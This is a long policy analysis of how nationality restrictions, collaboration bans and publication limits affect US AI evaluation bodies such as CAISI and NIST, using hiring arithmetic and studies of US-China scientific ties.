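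The calculation assumes that p_c stays the same after the rule takes effect. If foreign services turned to the remaining staff and raised each citizen's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, the institute would have an extra 0.05 thefts a year on average across its 100 citizens. That would cancel a third of the gain in the middle row.

It also treats every theft as equally bad. Someone who reports to a foreign intelligence service may do far more damage than someone who copies files for a start-up, and if such people are more common among the excluded group, the rule prevents more harm than the table implies. We can account for this by multiplying each group's chance of theft by the average harm of a theft by that group: n × (p_f × h_f − p_c × h_c). Harm also depends heavily on the post. Even a small difference in risk could justify a bar for someone who reads classified threat reports,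 but for an engineer who writes open-source testing software, both harms are close to zero, so the rule would prevent very little.

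## What restrictions cost in staff and applicants

The estimates of prevented theft assumed that an institute could replace 30 foreign nationals with 30 equally good citizens at no cost. In practice, an institute with a nationality rule loses skilled work because some people cannot apply, some staff leave, and some people who are still eligible lose interest. Each loss needs its own estimate, because a government can cause one without the others. CAISSI's citizenship rule mainly prevents people from applying, since the centre has no foreign employees to drive out. NIST, its parent agency, caused staff to leave in early 2026 when it moved to limit how long foreign researchers could stay.

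### Where leading AI researchers come from

Analysts have no good public data on AI researchers' citizenship, so they use the country of each researcher's first degree instead. The most recent count, by The Economist in 2026, covered almost 4,000 authors of 600 randomly chosen papers at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in the field. Among authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent took their first degree in China and about as many in the United States.

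By the same method, 31 per cent of leading researchers at American institutions in 2019 were American and 27 per cent were Chinese (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025). By 2022 the Chinese share had reached 38 per cent (KrASIA, *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*), and the two groups together made up 75 per cent (MacroPolo, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, 2023). The share from the rest of the world therefore fell from 42 per cent in 2019 to about 30 per cent in 2025. A rule that admitted citizens and allied nationals would still exclude most Chinese researchers, the largest foreign group.

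Companies depend on foreign talent too. The first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). The Chinese share looks lower at OpenAI, where The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, though the list included marketing and design staff.

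The country of a researcher's first degree does not establish nationality. Many people with Chinese or Indian degrees have become Americans, and some people with American degrees are foreign nationals. NeurIPS authors also imperfectly represent evaluators, who may come from computer security or biology and never have published at an AI conference. The Economist adds that Chinese researchers may have stronger career reasons to present at NeurIPS, while much of America's best talent works at secretive companies.

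### Ten specialist posts

Suppose an American institute wants to fill ten specialist posts from people already working in the country, and that this pool matches the 2025 conference figures. Assume that everyone with an American first degree is a citizen and that a fifth of the others have naturalised. The fifth is a guess, but citizenship takes so long that most foreign researchers under 35 will not have it yet. Citizens are then the 35 per cent with American first degrees plus a fifth of the remaining 65 per cent, or 48 per cent of the pool.

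If the ten posts are similar and 100 good people would apply, the institute can fill them all with citizens. But only about five of the ten strongest applicants would be eligible, so the institute would have to go down to about the 21st name on its list. Whether this matters depends on how much better the third-ranked applicant is than the twentieth. For general programming the difference may be small.

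A citizens-only rule is more likely to leave a post empty when the post needs a rare combination of skills. An institute might want someone who knows both virology and how to attack a model's safeguards, and only three such people may be willing to take a government job. If a share s of the field are citizens and m suitable people are available, the chance that none of them is a citizen is (1 − s)^m. With s at 48 per cent and m at three, that is 0.52³, or 14 per cent. Across ten such posts, an average of 1.4 would stay empty.

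The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates and other guesses about naturalisation. The 35 per cent column applies if no one with a foreign first degree has become a citizen, and the 61 per cent column applies if two-fifths have.

| Suitable people available for each post | Empty posts out of ten if 35% are citizens | If 48% are citizens | If 61% are citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
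| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A citizenship rule therefore does little harm to hiring when a post has ten suitable candidates, but a great deal when it has two or three. An institute can tell which case applies by counting the suitable applicants for its last few vacancies.

The table overstates the effect of the rule itself, because a government without one would still vet people and turn some away. If vetting removed half of the noncitizens, the institute could draw on 74 per cent of the field. With three candidates a post, it would expect about 0.2 posts in ten to be empty, so replacing vetting with a citizenship rule would leave a little more than one additional post in ten unfilled. A rule that admitted permanent residents would also leave 74 per cent of the field if half of the noncitizens held that status.

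### Researchers who leave

In the best-known study of departures, *Caught in the Crossfire* (*PNAS*, 2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin, Ju Li and colleagues used a database of more than 200 million scientific papers to follow scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States. They counted a departure when a scientist's papers began to carry a foreign address. Yearly departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

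The rise began well before the China Initiative started in 2018. Departures sped up afterwards, but so did Chinese spending on science, and the pandemic disrupted travel in the last two years of the data. The number of Chinese-born scientists in America also grew over the decade, so departures would have increased even if each scientist had been no more likely to leave. The researchers inferred Chinese descent from names, so their figures include both Chinese citizens and Americans whose families arrived generations ago. The figures show that many people left, but not how many of those departures security policy caused.

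Newer work on AI suggests that established researchers mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 conference sample who had been working at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. The loss was a little over 2 per cent a year, during a period that included the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays. The sample is small and covers only people who had already reached the top conference.

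A few departures can still matter a great deal. Sheehan and Zhuang found that two of the ten launched start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at some of China's top universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Scientists also leave in the ordinary course of their careers. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) estimates that about one in four scientists with American doctorates eventually leave the country, and most of them were never subject to a nationality rule. An institute estimating how many staff it loses to nationality restrictions should therefore count only departures above its normal turnover.

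The Hoover Institution's findings on the 356 researchers who wrote papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek are gloomier. More than half have never had an affiliation outside China, and most of those who trained in the United States went home. The second finding is skewed, because a list of people at a Chinese company leaves out most of those who stayed in the United States. The first is more informative, because it means that a Chinese laboratory can now reach the frontier with few people whom an American rule could have kept in the United States or driven away.

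### People who stop applying

Xie and colleagues also reported a survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for federal grants. Yet 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

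The respondents were volunteers reached with help from the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, and frightened people may have been more willing to answer. Many more people also consider leaving than leave. If 61 per cent of a group consider it and 13 per cent leave within six years, an official who plans for 61 per cent will badly overestimate the loss.

The finding about grants matters most for an evaluation body. Many of these professors were American citizens and eligible for the grants, but they wanted to avoid them because any mistake on a federal form might have led to an investigation. A government could discourage citizens from applying for jobs in the same way if it treated their foreign relatives or past collaborators as grounds for suspicion. A citizenship rule alone is less frightening than a prosecution, though, and the survey is not direct evidence that CAISI's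 rule deters Americans of Chinese descent.

Younger researchers seem to respond more strongly than established ones. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues compared ethnically Chinese graduate students with others before and after US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019 the Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became only 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Students who went elsewhere tended to choose other English-speaking countries, where UK AISI recruits.

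This trend has continued in AI. By The Economist's count, the share of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who had stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 to 28 per cent. Recent returners who spoke to journalists cited good jobs and family as well as American suspicion. According to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed an AI doctorate in the United States through 2018 had stayed for at least five years. Officials who still plan around that figure may be out of date.

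Other policies also deter people. On 15 September 2026 the United States began limiting student and exchange visitors to stays of at most four years (McKenzie and Taylor 2026, *FYI science policy news*), and a coalition of universities' staff, students and unions is challenging the limit in court. Employers also face a $100,000 fee on some skilled-worker visas. A fall in foreign applicants to an evaluation body this year would therefore be hard to attribute to the body's own rules.

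Deterring even a small share of candidates matters when candidates are scarce. In the example of ten posts with three candidates each, if a tenth of the eligible citizens lost interest because of how the government treats their colleagues, the expected number of empty posts would rise from 1.4 to 1.8.

### NIST's three-year limit

NIST gives laboratory access to non-employees, including students, postdoctoral researchers and company scientists. It calls those who are not American citizens, including permanent residents, foreign national associates. A government official put their number at about 500 in early 2026. CAISI cannot hire them, but an agency can use guest status to work with foreign experts it may not employ.

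Staff began to hear in January that NIST would limit these stays. According to Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026), graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two years and could apply for a third. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. Laboratory heads would have to show that no qualified American was available before taking on a foreign researcher.

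People from "high risk" countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, were to be reviewed first, by 31 March, followed by those from "medium risk" countries by 30 September and those from close allies such as Britain and Canada by the end of the year. The limit on stays counted time already spent there, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), so someone who had already been there for three years had no time left. A science doctorate usually takes five years or more. Staff understood that the limit covered permanent residents too.

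James Kushmerick, who directs NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February. Staff asked him who had made the decision and whether the leadership understood what it would do to their research. Nobody gave them a written policy. Some researchers found out from a database, where the end dates of their agreements had changed, in some cases to 31 March. Weeks earlier, Kushmerick had told a House committee that the country did not have enough domestic or even international talent to fill its quantum science jobs.

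Group leaders told foreign researchers to look for other posts, and some leaders stood to lose eight or more people. Physicists at the University of Colorado looked for new laboratories for their students and for money to cover rent and food. Students ran phone banks to call members of Congress, and senior scientists asked the local quantum industry for help. A senior scientist told Physics Today that managers had suggested hiring an American, having the foreign researcher train the new hire, and then letting the foreign researcher go.

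That advice assumes the foreign employee will stay long enough to train a successor, but a retroactive limit gives them a reason to leave sooner. One colleague had spent years building an experiment that nobody else knew how to run.

NIST first spoke publicly about the limits on 17 February. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, it called them a proposed update to its criteria and said they were not final, but the outlet's sources inside the agency said managers were already applying them. NIST also described the programme as one for short-term collaborations, though some foreign researchers had been there for ten years or more.

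Two days later Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and her colleague April McClain Delaney wrote to Burkhardt to complain of "secretive, slapdash policy changes" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked how NIST had developed the policy and whether anyone could appeal, and warned that companies rely on foreign scientists to work with NIST and use its equipment. They asked for a briefing by 25 February and had received no answer by then.

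### The security case and the 2023 audit

NIST said the criteria would ensure that foreign associates served its mission and would reduce risk to the nation. It cited a 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research and its own research security framework. Some members of Congress had a broader worry. At the hearing with Kushmerick, Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, argued that America was "educating our competitors" by training scientists who then go home to China.

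The framework does not obviously call for a time limit on everyone. Its 2025 risk matrix treats affiliations with universities or military bodies in certain countries as signs of high risk. Those ties can be checked for each person, and a Canadian with none of them would pass, but the three-year limit would have removed the Canadian anyway. The limit also treated a long stay as a problem, whereas British vetting rules call for one.

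GAO, the congressional auditor, had examined the same programme three years earlier. *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023) found that NIST worked with about 800 foreign associates and 1,700 American ones in an average year. Since 2020, a security team had reviewed every foreign associate before acceptance and once a year afterwards, checking their funding, past employers, links to foreign talent programmes and the possible military uses of their research. Citizens of countries that the US listed as state sponsors of terrorism, which then included Iran, Cuba and North Korea, could not take part unless they were permanent residents.

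Between fiscal years 2020 and 2022, NIST reviewed about 1,900 foreign associates and rejected two, both because of worrying ties to foreign governments. It rated ten others, all Chinese citizens, as medium to high risk. A check against a database used by law enforcement and intelligence agencies found nothing of concern on any of them. NIST admitted all ten with extra precautions, most often security training for the staff around them.

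The low rejection rate may mean that few dangerous people apply, that NIST scientists do not sponsor candidates who would fail, or that reviewers miss some who are dangerous. GAO examined the process and did not try to count thefts, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right. They do suggest that, on the evidence NIST had collected, a retroactive limit would have brought little benefit for the number of people lost, because the agency would have removed hundreds whom it had already reviewed, some of them several times.

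GAO's main criticism of the review was that NIST did not ask its American associates about foreign talent programmes, outside appointments or research funding, and that its security team did not review those associates. GAO recommended that NIST collect this information from citizens as well, and NIST agreed. That would have caught undisclosed ties like those that Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, lied about, which a limit on foreigners could not catch.

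### Where the policy stands

On 24 February senior managers told scientists that the decisions were not final. On 6 March Burkhardt sent staff their first written message about them, denying any "explicit ban" on associates from any country or any fixed limit on their stay. Boulder Reporting Lab found that managers had stopped shortening agreements but had not restored those they had already cut. Burkhardt also said that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, so the limits could return.

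The day before, at the Senate hearing on Arvind Raman's nomination as NIST director, John Hickenlooper of Colorado had asked him about reports that NIST had tried to expel more than 500 researchers. Raman, who emigrated from India and spent a month at NIST early in his career, said he knew of the matter only from the press. He promised access to "the best talent" with safeguards, but would not commit to letting the current doctoral students finish.

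Raman took office on 30 June (NIST, 2026) and, as head of the agency, is also running CAISSI for now. The March email appears to be NIST's most recent public statement on the limits. In August, a White House science strategy included the goal of "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields that matter for national security. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, notes that the previous year's National Security Strategy had said that global talent undercuts American workers. The new wording supports Raman's promise, but it does not settle whether a foreign student's three-year agreement will be renewed.

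Several foreign researchers were leaving despite the retreat, one insider said, and the chief executive of Icarus Quantum, which used NIST's facilities, announced that the company would leave Colorado. Nobody has published a count of departures, and most of the people who described the damage spoke anonymously and opposed the policy. Still, the agency lost staff and a partner over rules that it later said did not exist. A government that wants to restrict access can avoid these losses by writing the rule down first and applying it only to new agreements.

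### Adding up the three losses

The institute from the theft calculation has 100 technical staff, 30 of them foreign nationals. Suppose it dismisses all 30 at once, each post stays empty for six months, and each replacement works at half speed for another six. The institute loses nine months of work per post, or 22.5 person-years in total. If five of the other 70 staff also leave in protest or worry, it loses almost four more person-years.

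The shortage of candidates continues after that. Suppose the institute fills 15 posts in a normal year, five of them in rare specialisms with three candidates each. At the 14 per cent rate above, on average 0.7 of those five posts would fail to attract a suitable citizen each year. If each stays empty for a year, the institute loses 0.7 years of work annually.

On the high assumption, that foreign nationals are six times as likely to steal as citizens, the rule prevents one theft in about seven years, and the institute loses roughly 31 years of skilled work in that time. On the low assumption, the rule prevents one theft in 670 years, and the institute loses about 490 years of work. Applying the rule only to new recruits would avoid most of the initial loss, but the security gain would arrive more slowly. On the high assumption, the work lost per theft prevented would fall from 31 years to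 about five.

All of these inputs are guesses that a director could replace with the institute's own records. The results are most sensitive to the theft rate, which nobody knows. Thirty-one years of work might be worth giving up to prevent the theft of a method for defeating the safeguards of every major model, but it would be far too much to give up to prevent the leak of a draft report.

### Can citizens fill the gap?

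A government can train citizens, as Raman suggested when he told senators that the country should encourage more undergraduates to take doctorates. The United States already offers scholarships for cybersecurity degrees to citizens and permanent residents in return for public service. Training citizens is probably the best long-term answer for work that must stay with citizens, such as relating test results to classified intelligence. But a student who starts a doctorate this year will be ready in about 2031, and the institute needs people to test models that will appear next month.

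Another argument is that cleared citizens stay longer. They have a reason to use a clearance they waited months for, and they have no visa that might expire. But private contractors pay well for people with clearances, which makes it easier to leave. A foreign researcher whose employer sponsors their visa may also find it harder to change jobs than a citizen does. Comparing how long the two groups stay would require staff records from bodies that employ both, which CAISSI does not.

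CAISI's quick succession of leaders, all presumably citizens, gives little support to the idea that citizenship brings stability. They seem to have left because of politics and other opportunities.

Pay also makes hiring harder. The general federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading AI company offers an experienced researcher, whatever the researcher's nationality. Special hiring powers can raise the ceiling for a few people. An institute may gain more eligible applicants by raising pay than by dropping its citizenship rule, though it could do both, and higher pay would also help attract foreign applicants.

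### How much of CAISSI's size is due to its rule

Budget explains most of the staffing gap between CAISI and UK AISI. At UK AISI's ratio of budget to technical staff, CAISI could afford about a dozen people. Its true number may well be higher, because UK AISI spends part of its budget on grants and computing. But even if CAISI changed who may apply, it could not employ 100 people on $10 million a year.

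CAISI was not hiring for any of its six teams at the end of September, so its nationality rule could not have been keeping open posts unfilled at that time. The rule may have affected who filled earlier posts, and some strong candidates never applied, but outsiders cannot count them. UK AISI recruits under a looser rule and is much larger, but it also has more money, steadier political support and a hiring exemption that lets it move quickly, so comparing the two bodies does not isolate the effect of nationality restrictions.

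The rule would matter more if Congress gave the centre money to grow. The House bill would allow 15 expert posts. If each had three suitable candidates and 48 per cent of the field were citizens, a citizen-only search would leave about two posts empty. With two candidates each, it would leave about four empty.

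## What restrictions cost in joint research and published findings

An institute that filled every post with citizens would still lose something if its staff could no longer work with foreign partners or publish their findings. Economists have measured the loss from reduced foreign collaboration, though mostly among university scientists in fields far from AI evaluation. Nobody has measured the loss from unpublished findings, but the US government reportedly began withholding some of its evaluation results in June 2026, and NIST's list of publications gives a fair idea of which ones.

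### How economists measure lost collaboration

Comparing the number of joint papers or citations before and after a policy is misleading because other things change at the same time. Recent papers, for example, tend to have fewer citations than old ones because readers have had less time to find them. Economists therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among scientists exposed to the policy with the change among similar scientists who were not.

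In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wrote to universities calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with those whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The first group averaged 383.8 citations a year before the letter and 147.4 afterwards, or 38.4 per cent of the earlier figure. The second group went from 114.0 to 47.9, or 42.0 per cent. Citations fell in both groups mostly because newer papers had had less time to be cited. The effect of the investigations is the gap between the groups. Dividing 38.4 by 42.0 gives 0.91, so the scientists with Chinese co-authors did about 9 per cent worse than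 the others.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers can check this for the years before the policy, but they can't prove it for the years after. The scientists with Chinese partners also started out publishing about twice as many papers as the other group. Jia and colleagues adjusted for this difference in several ways and got similar results.

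### The NIH investigations

By July 2021 the investigations had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and nine in ten of the cases involved money or activities in China. Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had collaborated only with scientists in other foreign countries. After adjustment, the first group published about 2 per cent fewer papers in the medical literature from 2019 to 2021, but its citations fell by about 10 per cent. These scientists did not make up the loss by working more with scientists in other countries.

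Even if all 214 investigated scientists had been in the first group, they would have made up 0.6 per cent of it, so most of the loss probably came from scientists who were not investigated. The fall was no larger at universities with publicly known cases than at others. The study's interviews with 12 scientists suggest why. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and some feared that any mistake on a federal form would bring intense scrutiny. Several had lost access to students, equipment or laboratories in China. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed the laboratory.

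The study cannot show whether the citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it. The pandemic may also have contributed, though the decline began before it, in 2019, and was larger in fields with more US-China collaboration.

### Researchers in China

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) followed 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors and 17,858 who had relied on Europeans, from 2013 to 2021. After 2018, the first group published only about 1 per cent fewer papers, but its papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of journals fell by about 9 per cent and its citations by 6 per cent. These researchers found as many new co-authors as before, mostly outside the United States, but the replacements had weaker publication records, and the gap had not begun to close by 2021.

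This study also estimates how much output a researcher loses when one partner drops out, which is probably its most useful finding for an institute. Suppose a Chinese researcher writes a paper with three other people, one of them American. If the American does a quarter of the work and drops out, the researcher would be expected to lose a quarter of a paper. The estimated loss was about four times as large, equivalent to the whole paper. Researchers in the top third by earlier citations lost the most, about 13 per cent of their citations, compared with about 6 per cent for those in the middle third.

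Researchers became slightly more likely to publish with a long-standing American co-author and less likely to publish with a new one. Most of the damage from a policy of this kind may therefore appear years later, because fewer new partnerships formed.

The study's result depends on adjusting for the right factors, because without statistical adjustments the two groups often followed different trends even before 2018. The study also cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH investigations that began three months earlier, because it treats all the American restrictions of 2018 as one event.

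Policy does not cause every fall in joint research. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The share fell least in engineering, which has obvious military uses, by 2.7 percentage points, while in psychology it fell by 17.3. If security policy had been the main cause, one would expect larger falls in fields with military uses. The paper attributes most of the change to the growth of research inside China. That growth is a good reason to distrust raw counts, but it does not explain why, in data from Aghion and colleagues, the American share of co-authors on Chinese papers fell from 2018 onward while the European share kept rising.

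*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) is the study closest to AI, but it provides the weakest evidence. It links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States. However, it tracks trends without a comparison group, and the period includes the pandemic.

### Scientists of Chinese descent in America

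Flynn and colleagues compared 45,177 ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States with 228,139 similar scientists of other backgrounds. After 2016, the ethnically Chinese scientists became 8 to 11 per cent less productive than the others and 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Flynn and colleagues roughly estimate that about 1,860 additional people stopped.

The timing matters because 2016 was two years before the China Initiative. The decline also affected scientists with no professional ties to China, and people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom probably grew up in America. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility was the main cause and formal policy a smaller one. If they are right, an institute may lose people because of what politicians say about its staff, regardless of its written rule.

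Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output among researchers in China who had relied on citing American work. This seems to contradict Aghion and colleagues, but they studied researchers who wrote papers with Americans. Anyone can read a published paper, so it makes sense that losing a co-author would hurt more. Flynn and colleagues' data also stop in 2019, which may be too early to show much effect.

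Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had other foreign co-authors. After the tensions began, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. Some of that gap may reflect people who stopped applying for grants, as many scientists of Chinese descent told surveyors they wanted to do. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the second.

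Many of these scientists changed their research topics, and those who did had no significant shortfall in federal funding. But changing topics did not protect scientists in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, scientists of Asian descent, or those early in their careers.

| Study | Who was exposed | Comparison group | Years | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | US life scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2015–21 | Medical papers down 2%, citations down 10% |
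| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with American co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 2013–21 | Papers down 1%, top-journal papers down 9%, citations down 6% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese scientists in the US | Other scientists in the US | 2013–19 | Output down 8–11%, 10% more likely to stop publishing |
| Li and colleagues | US scientists with Chinese co-authors | US scientists with other foreign co-authors | 2014–23 | Federal funding down 17.5% |

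### What the studies mean for a small team

These studies followed thousands of people, mostly at universities, who already had foreign partners or a reason to fear suspicion. An evaluation institute has a few dozen staff, and its main product is a test result that a developer or a minister needs within weeks, so citations are a poor measure of its work. The pressures were also different, because the NIH could end a scientist's career over a past omission, whereas applicants know about a citizenship rule for new staff before they apply.

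A small institute could not detect losses of this size in its own records. Suppose it publishes 20 reports a year and a new rule reduces that number by a tenth. The yearly total would vary by four or five reports through chance alone, so a fall of two would not stand out. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take about 40 years of records before the rule and 40 after it. A director may well be correct that a restriction has had no visible effect on output, but this is very weak evidence that it did no harm.

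The finding about partners who are hard to replace probably does carry over. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus may depend on one outside virologist who writes the questions and grades the answers. If a rule excludes that person, the institute is likely to lose the whole test, as the Chinese researchers seem to have lost whole papers. An institute can look for such cases in advance by listing its joint projects and asking which would stop if one partner left.

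The data on these policies are too recent to show how long the damage lasts. Britta Glennon, who worked on the study with Flynn, told R&D World that a large body of research finds that losing a collaborator permanently harms a scientist's productivity.

### The National Science Foundation's ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research outside medicine, announced a broader restriction on 8 July 2026. In a letter to the research community, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the agency said it would bar the use of its funds for joint work with any organisation on the US government's restricted-party lists, or with that organisation's employees. Lead researchers could not hold a post at a listed organisation or receive research support from one during the grant. They and their universities would have to certify this when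 applying.

*US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that NSF previously judged such projects case by case, weighing the risk against the benefit of working together. The letter says that reducing the risks of individual projects is no longer enough, and that matching the Pentagon's policy will make the rules more consistent and cut paperwork. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the change "commendable and commonsense" and wanted every federal agency to follow.

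The ban would apply by employer, so a Chinese citizen working at an American university could still join an NSF project. This fits the security concern better than a nationality rule, because the government has at least made a specific judgement about the organisation. But listing an organisation affects everyone who works there, including people in departments unrelated to weapons. The ban would block even a harmless project with one of them, which case-by-case review could allow.

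The ban would also do little to protect research that the partners intend to publish, since the listed organisation could read the results anyway. Supporters could reply that working together teaches unpublished skills. This is true, but the argument is stronger for laboratory techniques than for work such as a shared software benchmark. Federally funded papers with ties to restricted organisations had already become rarer, so the ban would affect a shrinking number of projects.

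The certification may have wider effects than the ban. A professor would have to vouch for every collaborator's employer against lists that the government can change at any time. The scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed gave up partnerships that were still legal, fearing the consequences of a reporting mistake, and a new certificate would give others the same reason to do so.

NSF planned to introduce the ban, along with revised grant rules, in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described it as a proposal. By then NSF had dropped some of its most controversial changes to grants, but research organisations warned that the remaining limits could complicate universities' compliance work and discourage partnerships that benefit the United States. CAISSI does not depend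 on NSF grants, but academics who build AI tests with NSF money would have to follow the rule.

### Executive Order 14409 and classified testing

An institute can lose the benefits of open science by keeping its results secret, even if it restricts no partner. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 moved part of the American testing effort toward secrecy, because classified cyber tests now determine which models the voluntary 30-day reviews cover. The director of the NSA makes the final decision on whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

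The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The centre, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the tests, has lost a third of its staff. It also says nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the testers and the developer disagree.

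The director of the NSA also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The public therefore does not know what the tests measure or where the threshold lies, and developers might not know either until the NSA tells them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency official helps to set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with long-standing government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for funding, though the checks would take time. They would help catch errors, but the public would still see nothing, and clearance rules would limit the checkers mostly to citizens.

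### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI (now CAISSI) to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, and that they worried about people misusing models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

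Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he accepts that the NSA's expertise is necessary, but argues that open findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

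CAISSI did not stop publishing entirely. By early December NIST had listed several new items since the reported instruction:

- an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the centre finished on 8 July and NIST released on 17 July;
- a preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July;
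- an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August;
- guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

The last assessment of an American model on the list dates from long before June, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute and ran a joint test with UK AISI. The instruction therefore changed the public record less than the headlines suggested. By May CAISI had published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations. Companies' confidentiality may account for much of that, and it would have limited publication regardless of the White House. The Commerce Department was also saying less before June. In May it removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and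 xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Two explanations fit this pattern, one based on security and the other on commercial and political interests. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so anyone could test the model and a government report would give attackers little new information. A report on a closed American model could reveal more, because CAISSI often sees these models before release and with reduced safeguards. The commercial and political explanation is that reports on Chinese models help American companies, while reports on American models might embarrass them. A CAISSI assessment of an American open-weight model would help distinguish the two explanations, because the security reason for not publishing would be weak there too.

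### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can compare evaluation bodies' findings only if those bodies publish them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. The cyber gap agrees with UK AISI's separate published estimate, which makes both estimates more believable.

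The same report would help a company decide whether to use the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking (hidden instructions that trick an AI system into working for someone else) better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it warned that people who run the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

The government published no evaluation to support its June bar on foreign nationals using Fable and Mythos, so nobody could check its case. An agency that wants companies and allies to accept a burdensome decision has a strong reason to show at least some of its evidence.

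Other testers usually get only the public version of a model, with its safeguards switched on, so they cannot easily replace results that a government withholds. They then have to rely on the developer's own account of what the model can do.

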